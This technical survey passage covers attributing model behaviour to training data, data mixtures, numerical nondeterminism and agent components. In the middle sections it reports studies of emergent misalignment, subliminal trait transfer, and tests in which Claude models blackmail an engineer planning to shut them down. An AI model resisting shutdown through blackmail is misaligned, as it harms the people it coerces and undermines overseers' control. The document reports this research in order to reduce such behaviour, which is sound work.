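Developers often want to explain a trait, such as malice or flattery, that appears in many answers. Tracing one of those answers back to training data can also turn up examples related to the answer's subject or wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these examples by tracing a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to the trait.

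The internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers, $a(x, \theta)$, for an input $x$. A simple classifier that learns to recognise the trait from these numbers can supply a direction $v$. The dot product $v \cdot a(x,\theta)$ then measures how strongly the trait is present. Using this as the measured behaviour gives a score of

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(x,\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

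for training example $z$, up to sign and scale.

To see why this helps, suppose the state has only two numbers, the first for malice and the second for legal vocabulary. A malicious answer that mentions several laws has the state $(2, 3)$. A malicious training example has $(3, 0)$, and a harmless tax guide has $(0, 4)$. Their dot products with the answer are 6 and 12, so the tax guide ranks first. Along the malice direction, $(1, 0)$, they score 3 and 0, so the malicious example ranks first.

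Kowal and colleagues saw something similar when they traced an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

They also derived two faster versions by dropping the Hessian and simplifying the gradients. Projection Difference measures the difference along $v$ between the model's internal state on the training answer and its state on the answer it would have given. Vector Filter uses only the state on the training answer. The table shows the time each method took to score 1,000 examples.

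| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 s | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 s | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 s | 20.4 |

Vector Filter is therefore the method with the speed-up of more than 20 times. The times exclude Hessian preparation, which the first two methods also need.

The researchers confirmed the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four datasets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the model's malice score, which another model assigned by judging its answers. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. On the insecure code dataset, the malice score was about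 1 out of 100 after training on all the data and about 10 after training on a small, high-scoring part of it.

The versions that need less compute did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with the offensive opinions. They did much worse on the faulty mathematics, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues recommend the gradient-based methods when the training data and the behaviour are very different.

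Vector Filter, however, did best on real conversations. Fine-tuning an older Qwen2 model on all of OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written chats, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions and a malice score of 0.8.

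### Harmful behaviour after fine-tuning

In their study of emergent misalignment, Paulo and colleagues also tested whether influence scores are informative across the whole ranking. They divided their bad-advice examples into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it. In between, the rate generally rose with influence, though not at every step.

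These results are more encouraging than those from Luo and colleagues' experiments on refusals, in which deleting 2.5% of the examples had unstable effects. Paulo and colleagues changed much more of the data, and all of it was bad advice.

The same training data can affect different models differently. On bad advice about cars, influence scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, but on career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from repeated runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When researchers used another model's scores to choose which examples to remove before retraining Olmo 3, the removal generally had a smaller effect than when they used Olmo 3's own scores.

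The researchers could not fully explain what made an example influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence score did.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of this behaviour in pretraining. They took four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and compared versions fine-tuned on harmful advice with versions fine-tuned on harmless advice. Using a tool that splits a model's internal state into many features, they found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to bypass safety rules were stronger in the harmful versions. Strengthening one such feature in a harmless version of the largest model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after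 harmful fine-tuning.

They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. The documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The researchers think that the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing matters. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the features, not by estimated influence, and used public web data because the models' own pretraining data were unknown. They fine-tuned models that were already trained, so their tests don't show which documents originally gave rise to the features.

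### Data that look unrelated

The data responsible for a behaviour sometimes have no visible connection to it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment.

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
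2. They discard any output that refers to cats.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. It is hard to say whether this explains the GPT results, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

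Text search couldn't trace this preference, because the numbers share no words or meaning with cats. The best evidence that the data cause it comes from comparing the student with a second one trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) made this comparison for eight new kinds of task, and an animal preference passed to the student in all eight. The comparison measures the effect of the teacher's whole dataset and doesn't show which sequences carry the preference. The paper also presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the student worse at the task.

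In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on number sequences often made students more likely to express either the teacher's trait, such as a favourite colour, or a related one. A developer who tested only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss part of the data's influence.

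## Measuring the effect of whole datasets

Developers usually make decisions about whole sources of training data, such as whether to license a collection of books, how much code to include, or whether to leave out a website. Researchers can measure what a source contributes with a dataset ablation, which applies leave-one-out retraining to the whole source. A source may contain billions of tokens, so its effect is usually easier to distinguish from training noise than the effect of a single document. But removing a source takes out a large amount of training data, and the result depends on what replaces it.

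### What replaces the missing data

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test when trained on 80 billion tokens of web text and 20 billion of code, but 44 when trained on the web text alone. Part of that drop comes from losing the code and part from training on a fifth less data. If the developer replaces the code with 20 billion more tokens of web text, the model scores 46.

The 6-point drop measures the effect of removing the code without replacing it, which matters to a developer who is short of data. A developer with plenty of text but a fixed computing budget would be more interested in the 4-point drop, which measures the effect of replacing the code with the same amount of extra web text. Replacing it with mathematics could give a different result. A developer who runs out of new web text has to repeat old text, which adds another difference between the two models.

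*MixtureVitae* (2025) reports an ablation of a pretraining dataset at 100 billion tokens. Without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.47 to 0.03. Without the web text, it fell only to 0.41. If the runs were equally long, removing the web text also gave the instruction data a larger share of the training tokens, which may have hidden some of the web text's contribution.

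Developers often test a new source by adding it instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training smaller models on data that came half from the mixture used in the previous large run and half from the new source. Every candidate source replaces the same material, so the results are comparable. However, a small dataset would make up far less than half of the final mixture, so this kind of test is better for finding out whether a source helps or harms than for estimating how much effect a realistic amount would have.

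Removing a data source and training on it alone can also give very different impressions of its influence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used both designs on the pairs of better and worse answers used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. It measured how well the model detected concepts that researchers had inserted into its internal state. The table gives the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, in percentage points. With all the data, the figure was 14.4.

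| Domain | Trained without it | Trained on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Language-processing tasks | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| Safety | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Following instructions | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Science | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| General | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| Code | 14.2 | 8.3 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 2 points, so most of the drops in the middle column could be noise. The paper concludes that no single domain is necessary or sufficient, although multilingual data alone matched the full dataset on this measure. Removing code made no measurable difference, either because code doesn't matter for this behaviour or because the other domains teach the same thing. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing combinations of sources, as the Shapley value does.

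### Using small models to choose data for large ones

Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset costs too much, so developers train small models and assume that the datasets would rank in the same order for large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Earlier public collections had compared at most six datasets. Four of the 25 datasets were versions of Dolma, a large public corpus, each with a different part removed: code, code and mathematics, Reddit posts, or instruction examples.

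The datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether results from small models predicted which dataset produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Predictions from 150-million-parameter models were correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these models needs about 2% of the computation of the large one, because it has fewer parameters and trains on proportionally fewer tokens. Eight methods that extrapolate a trend across several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

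Some of the mistakes probably matter little. For some datasets, the large model's accuracy on most tests varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so many of the misjudged pairs may have been nearly equal. Small models also get almost every programming problem wrong, so their accuracy is little help in comparing datasets on those tests. Using the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead improved predictions on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but didn't help on two mathematics tests.

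Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can mislead, because developers tune the settings of a large run to the data they have chosen. In one of their tests, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same web dataset, which differed in how strictly the researchers had removed repetitive text.

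A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is roughly

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L^\top H_{\text{val}}\, \nabla L.$$

The first term measures how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and the second measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose the change in loss is $-3\eta + 20\eta^2$ for dataset A and $-2\eta + 5\eta^2$ for dataset B, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by 0.0195. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so the ranking reverses.

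Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. They compared 23 datasets, including six made by leaving one domain out of the Pile, a training corpus, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small and large models rose from below 0.75 at standard learning rates to above 0.92 at much lower rates. The largest models had about 1 billion parameters and saw each document only once, so they didn't test the remedy on repeated data.

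Repetition is a separate source of error. If a high-quality dataset has $n$ tokens and makes up a share $h$ of a run of $T$ tokens, the model sees it $Th/n$ times. For example, the model sees a dataset of 100 million tokens 10 times if it makes up 10% of a 10-billion-token run. In a test run a sixteenth as long with the same share, the model sees less than two thirds of the dataset, with no repeats. The test run can't measure the harm from too much repetition, so it makes a large share look better than it is.

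In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) correct for this by shrinking the dataset along with the run. In the example, a sixteenth of the dataset would appear 10 times in the short run. They mixed WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web text, and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. The table shows the gap between the predicted and best shares of web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, where an error of 0.85 means 85 percentage points.

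| Test run lengths used | Tokens per mixture, relative to the full run | Ordinary method | Matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Matching the repetition rate greatly improves the prediction when a developer can test only one short run length, though it made the prediction worse for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. With two or more run lengths, extrapolating the trend works about as well as matching, or better.

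### Predicting loss from the mixture

An ablation compares only two points, a source's current share and zero. Developers usually need to know the effect of every share in between. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained models on different mixtures and fitted a formula for the loss on each kind of text:

$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big).$$

Here $r_j$ is source $j$'s share of the training tokens, and $c_i$ is the loss on text of type $i$ that no change in the mixture can remove. More data from source $j$ lowers the loss on type $i$ if $t_{ij}$ is negative and raises it if $t_{ij}$ is positive.

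With two sources, each loss depends on a single share. Suppose code makes up a share $r$ of the data and web text makes up the rest, and the fitted formulas are

$$L_{\text{code}} = 1 + e^{-4r}, \qquad L_{\text{web}} = 3 + 0.5\,e^{-2(1-r)}.$$

The developer cares equally about both kinds of text, so the measured behaviour is the average loss.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
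|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.000 | 3.068 | 2.534 |
| 25% | 1.368 | 3.112 | 2.240 |
| 50% | 1.135 | 3.184 | 2.160 |
| 75% | 1.050 | 3.303 | 2.177 |
| 100% | 1.018 | 3.500 | 2.259 |

The average loss is lowest at about 56% code, where adding a little more code lowers the loss on code just enough to offset the rise in loss on web text. The table also shows that a source's share is a poor guide to its effect. In the even mixture, replacing all the code with web text raises the average loss by 0.374, nearly four times the 0.099 rise from replacing all the web text with code. The best share of code also depends on how much weight the developer gives to code. If code counted for only 10% of the average, the best share would be about 20%.

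For real data, Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 for code and under 0.01 for books and web text. They then used small runs to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model, which performed about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps. Most pairs of sources had little effect on each other, but there were exceptions. For example, dialogue helped with internet text, while code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

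*RegMix* trains many tiny models on different mixtures of data, fits a regression to their results, and uses it to search for the best mixture. When the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models, 1,000 times larger than the tiny ones, on 64 mixtures, the one *RegMix* chose performed best. Web text correlated more strongly with scores on downstream tasks than Wikipedia did, although developers usually consider Wikipedia higher in quality.

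The formulas disagree about whether the best mixture changes as models grow. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compared two versions. The additive version is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $h_i$ is a source's share, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. Only the second term depends on the mixture, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. The joint version lets $A$ and $B$ depend on the mixture too, so the best mixture can change.

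They fitted both versions to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 and 7 billion. The simpler additive version predicted the loss more accurately on books, code and two collections of web text, with errors of 0.3% to 1.2%, while the joint version did better on scientific papers. These results don't establish which version is better, because Zhou and colleagues found that the best share of a small dataset falls steeply as training gets longer and the data repeat. The small runs used for fitting took about four times as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter model once. That much computation is worthwhile only if the developer plans to train a much larger model or will reuse the formula.

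These formulas fit well but don't explain why sources interact. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, suggest that all sources teach the same common skills but different rare ones, and that a model can hold only a limited number of skills. Giving code more weight would therefore let rare coding skills displace rare skills from other sources. A formula based on this idea fitted the losses better than earlier formulas and used fewer constants. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model size in its formula and predicts benchmark accuracy directly. Fitting the constants remains a weak point. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, traced the inconsistent results of earlier mixing methods to inaccurate estimates of them.

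### Changing behaviour by filtering or adding data

Loss and benchmark scores leave out much of what developers care about, such as whether a model produces abuse or breaks rules to reach a goal. Filtering whole documents out of the training data can reduce such behaviour, but it can also harm the model's general performance. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. Coalson's team used EK-FAC to score documents by their influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

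The document scores picked up common words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. Coalson's team therefore subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic output and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2% of the data. Penalising the model for learning these tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little effect on fluency. Penalising tokens is a stronger intervention than deleting them, so the comparison is uneven, but acting on 2% of the tokens still reduced toxicity far more than deleting half the documents.

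Adding data can have equally disproportionate effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests. In each test, the model could reach its goal by acting unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
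|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, even though the AI in the advice data takes no action itself. Its benefits also carried over better to a separate, broader audit, where the model trained on it scored best overall at avoiding misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

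A dataset's subject and format don't determine its effect either. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. A developer who tested only the first drafts could have concluded that advice data have little effect.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

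The advice data and the test-like dilemmas differ in several ways, including who faces the dilemma and how the researchers wrote the answers, so the experiments don't isolate the property that makes the effect carry over. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations per dataset gave similar results, so the number of conversations doesn't explain the effect. The researchers think explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action, but they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

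### When scoring individual examples helps

Matlin and colleagues argue that influence scores can supply this missing explanation. An ablation shows whether a source helps overall, but it can hide opposing effects. If half of a source raises the model's score by 3 points and the other half lowers it by 3, removing the whole source may change nothing. Influence scores for individual documents could separate the two halves.

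They recommend that developers work out what the highest-scoring documents have in common and turn that property into a rule for choosing data, rather than simply train on more of those documents. A document that helped a model early on may be redundant later, and one that was useless at first may help once the model has learned the basics. Developers should test the rule on new data, and could then reuse it without computing more influence scores.

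This position paper reports no new experiments, but it states that its argument fails if rules derived from influence scores don't beat simpler filters on new data. Both must get the same total computing budget, including the computation spent on scoring. The simpler filters include classifiers that rate text quality and filters based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. The paper proposes finding a rule on 10 billion tokens and testing it on a separate 20 billion.

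The evidence is mixed. The toxicity experiment is encouraging because scoring revealed why deleting documents had failed, and tokens chosen with a small model also worked for larger ones. But all the models trained on the same text, and Matlin and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't show whether the method would beat a low-compute token classifier once the compute used for scoring is counted. In Jiao and colleagues' pretraining comparison, a text-quality classifier did slightly better than gradient similarity and needed far less compute. That comparison used the scores to pick documents directly, so it tests the practice Matlin's team warns against more than the one they propose.

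Unstable scores would also make it hard to find a reliable rule. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) used LESS, the gradient method from DATE-LM's safety test, to choose 5% of a pool of fine-tuning examples for each of five benchmarks. They repeated the selection with five versions of the target questions that differed only in wording or layout. Of the examples that LESS chose for either of two versions, it chose only 48% for both with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and 40% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

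Their own method uses gradients from a single middle layer, where wording matters less, and combines them with text similarity. This raised the overlap to 58% and 49%. Fine-tuning on the examples it chose beat fine-tuning on random examples by 2.1 percentage points for Llama 2 and 1.0 for Qwen3. Even with this method, roughly a third of the chosen examples changed when only the wording or layout of the questions did, so a rule inferred from one set of questions may partly describe their phrasing.

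## Measuring the effect of software components

An AI model depends on some components that a developer can replace but can't switch off. These include the framework used to build and train the model, such as PyTorch, the libraries that do its arithmetic, the graphics processors (GPUs) it runs on, and the inference engine, which runs the finished model for users. Every version of a component is supposed to carry out the same calculation, but in practice replacing one slightly changes the numerical results, and sometimes the model's answers too.

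### Why the order of additions matters

Computers round most of the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps so few digits that the next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Starting with 1 and 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers, though with other numbers the results can still differ in the last digit.

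A GPU splits each of a model's many long sums into parts and works on them at the same time. In some operations, the GPU adds each part to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on timing and two identical runs can differ. Varying answers from a finished language model usually have a different cause, which Thinking Machines Lab identifies as changing server load in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. But servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the sums. The same question can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic depending on how many other people are using the service.

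Text generation can turn a tiny numerical difference into a different answer. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another run with the same question, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model always picked the most likely word, so it continued from "know" on the first run and from "have" on the second. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most likely word, and got 80 different answers. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

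Reproducing an output exactly requires control of the whole system. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets outsiders check an answer by rerunning the model and comparing the output byte for byte. To make the outputs match, the service fixes the GPU type, the driver and library versions, the order of additions and the random seed.

### Different answers with similar accuracy

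Swapping a component can change most of a model's answers without changing its average quality. Suppose moving to a new GPU changes the wording of 90 answers out of 100. If four of them go from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, the effect on accuracy is zero.

Yuan and colleagues measured changes in both output text and accuracy. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the text differed between setups for over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across setups in BF16.

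On AIME'24, a harder mathematics test, the standard deviation in BF16 was 9.15 points. The test has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation equals just under three questions.

A further experiment helps show whether some setups make the model more accurate. The researchers let the model choose words at random according to their probabilities, and averaged its AIME'24 accuracy over many attempts in each of six setups. In BF16, the standard deviation of these averages across setups was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per question and 0.4 points with 64. A real difference between setups would have remained however many attempts they averaged, so the setup seems to have acted mostly like another random seed. It can still mislead a developer who compares two models by running each once on a short test.

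Running everything in FP32 avoids most of this variation but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This kept the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) makes the same distinction for diffusion language models, which refine many words of an answer together instead of writing them one at a time. It varied the number format, GPU type and batch size. In a few comparisons of other factors, including one of GPU types, the batch size also changed between 1 and 32, so the paper doesn't attribute the differences it found there to the factor being tested.

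### Differences that arise during training

Rounding differences can also build up during training, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers by subject. A single addition operation was the only source of variation between runs. No two models had the same parameters, but all reached a similar loss, and their outputs differed from a fixed reference by only about four parts in a million on average. Fixing the order of the additions removed the variation but raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

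This network was tiny and trained for only ten passes through its data. Larger experiments have sometimes found substantial differences between runs. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) separated algorithmic randomness, such as random starting values and batch order, from variation due to the implementation, such as parallel processing and rounding. According to the summary in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026), algorithmic randomness changed accuracy by up to 10.8%, even with weak models excluded. Implementation alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. The gap between these two figures suggests that gains in some classes largely offset losses in others. All three figures are the largest differences found, so a typical pair of runs would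 be closer.

This variation is hard to divide among its causes. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier findings that the effects of different sources don't add up, and that removing the randomness from one part of the software only slightly reduces the total variation. This may be because the sources are redundant, as with duplicate training data. In one experiment they cite, changing a single parameter by the smallest possible amount produced a substantially different model.

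To judge whether a new framework or GPU makes a model better or worse, a developer therefore has to train the model several times with both the old and the new one. Coakley and Gundersen's experiments suggest that a few runs may not be enough. They trained models in 186 configurations, 100 times each, changing only the random seed between runs. Models that forecast time series had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. If a developer did only three runs with each option, one such run could make a harmless change look damaging.

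### Five agent parts in every combination

The parts around a model, such as its tools and instructions, have larger effects and are easier to switch off. *More Is Not Always Better* tested five parts of an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model reviews its progress after each step. Each part was a block of text in the agent's instructions. The main experiment ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with all 32 combinations of these parts on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

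The 32 scores are enough to calculate exact Shapley values. The table shows the average gain from adding tool use or planning to combinations of zero, one, two, three or four of the other parts. The Shapley value for each is the mean of its five averages.

| Other parts already on | Combinations | Average gain from tool use | Average gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.237 | −0.037 |
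| 1 | 4 | +0.145 | −0.058 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.151 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.170 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.183 | −0.003 |
| **Shapley value** | | **+0.177** | **−0.029** |

The row with four other parts gives the leave-one-out effects. Removing planning from the full agent raised its score only from 0.210 to 0.213, so planning would look harmless in an ordinary ablation. It lowered the score more when fewer parts were switched on. For example, adding it to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.204.

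On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, a single ablation instead exaggerates the harm done by planning. The best combination was tool use, reasoning and reflection, which got 43% of the problems right. Adding memory lowered this to 42%, and adding planning as well lowered it to 24%. Removing planning from the full agent therefore raises accuracy by 18 points, about three times the 5.7 points implied by its Shapley value of −0.057.

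Whether a component helps or hurts can also depend on which others are on. On HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.07, but adding it to an agent with planning, tool use and reflection raised the score by 0.09. The paper nevertheless reports that a simple sum of five separate effects explains 92% of the variance in the scores. Tool use alone accounts for about 86%, so the sum mostly reflects one large effect and is a poor guide to choosing the other components.

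The value for tool use also needs a qualification. The text that introduced the tools told the model how to submit its final answer, and agents without tools scored so low partly because they lacked this instruction.

All these HotpotQA figures come from one random seed. When the researcher repeated some combinations with ten seeds, tool use alone still beat the full agent, scoring 0.233 against 0.177. But some of the smaller differences did not replicate. Removing memory from the full agent raised the score by 0.044 in the single run but lowered the average by 0.007 over ten seeds. Rewording the instructions also changed the ranking of the combinations, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between wordings, although tool use alone beat the full agent in all three wordings tested.

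The effects also depend on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.07 for the 8-billion-parameter model but raised it by 0.07 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with tool use alone (0.396) as with all five parts (0.398). Interference between parts may therefore matter less for stronger models, though the results for these two larger models each come from a single seed.

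### Separating a plan from the text that carries it

In that study, "planning" meant telling the model to make a plan. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* tested the effect of giving the model a good plan, using customer-service tasks for a shop. Because a plan also makes the instructions longer, it compared the plans with shuffled words from the shop's policies, in the same format and with the same number of words. Across 265 matched pairs, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over the shuffled text, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4 points. The shuffled text did about as well as no guidance, so the gain probably came from the content of the plans. This is consistent with the negative value for planning on HotpotQA, because a model can benefit from a plan it could not have written itself.

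The same study tested a verifier, which checks the agent's work at the end and decides whether to accept it. By then the agent has already succeeded or failed, so the verifier can't affect the success rate, but it does affect how many failed attempts are accepted. It rejected 61% of the failed attempts and 17% of the successful ones, and lowered the share of all attempts that were wrong but accepted from 57% to 21%. A developer who measured only task success would conclude that the verifier had no influence.

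### Scoring tools for a single answer

A developer may want to know which of an agent's tools mattered for a particular answer. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates a Shapley value for each tool by running the agent on the same question with different sets of tools. With eight tools, there are 256 possible sets. The method always tests removing each tool on its own, then samples other sets at random, for about 130 runs in total.

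The measured behaviour is the similarity between the agent's answer and the one it gives with all its tools, according to an embedding model. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered this similarity by 0.67 on average, while removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05. This test is easy to pass because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool. A more informative test added four irrelevant tools, such as one for playing music. The expected tool, such as a calculator for arithmetic, scored highest for six of seven questions, with an average score of 0.53 compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools.

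Similarity to the full answer shows how much a component changes the answer, but not whether it makes the answer more correct. If a search tool finds an outdated page and the agent repeats the page's mistake, removing the tool changes the answer, so the tool gets a high score even though it made the answer wrong. To find out which tools help, a developer would have to score answers by correctness instead of similarity.

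### Credit within teams of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own role. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether leave-one-out effects identify the same important agents as Shapley values do. They ran teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks covering planning, office work, web research and programming. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned the work, while in others the agents worked separately or as equals.

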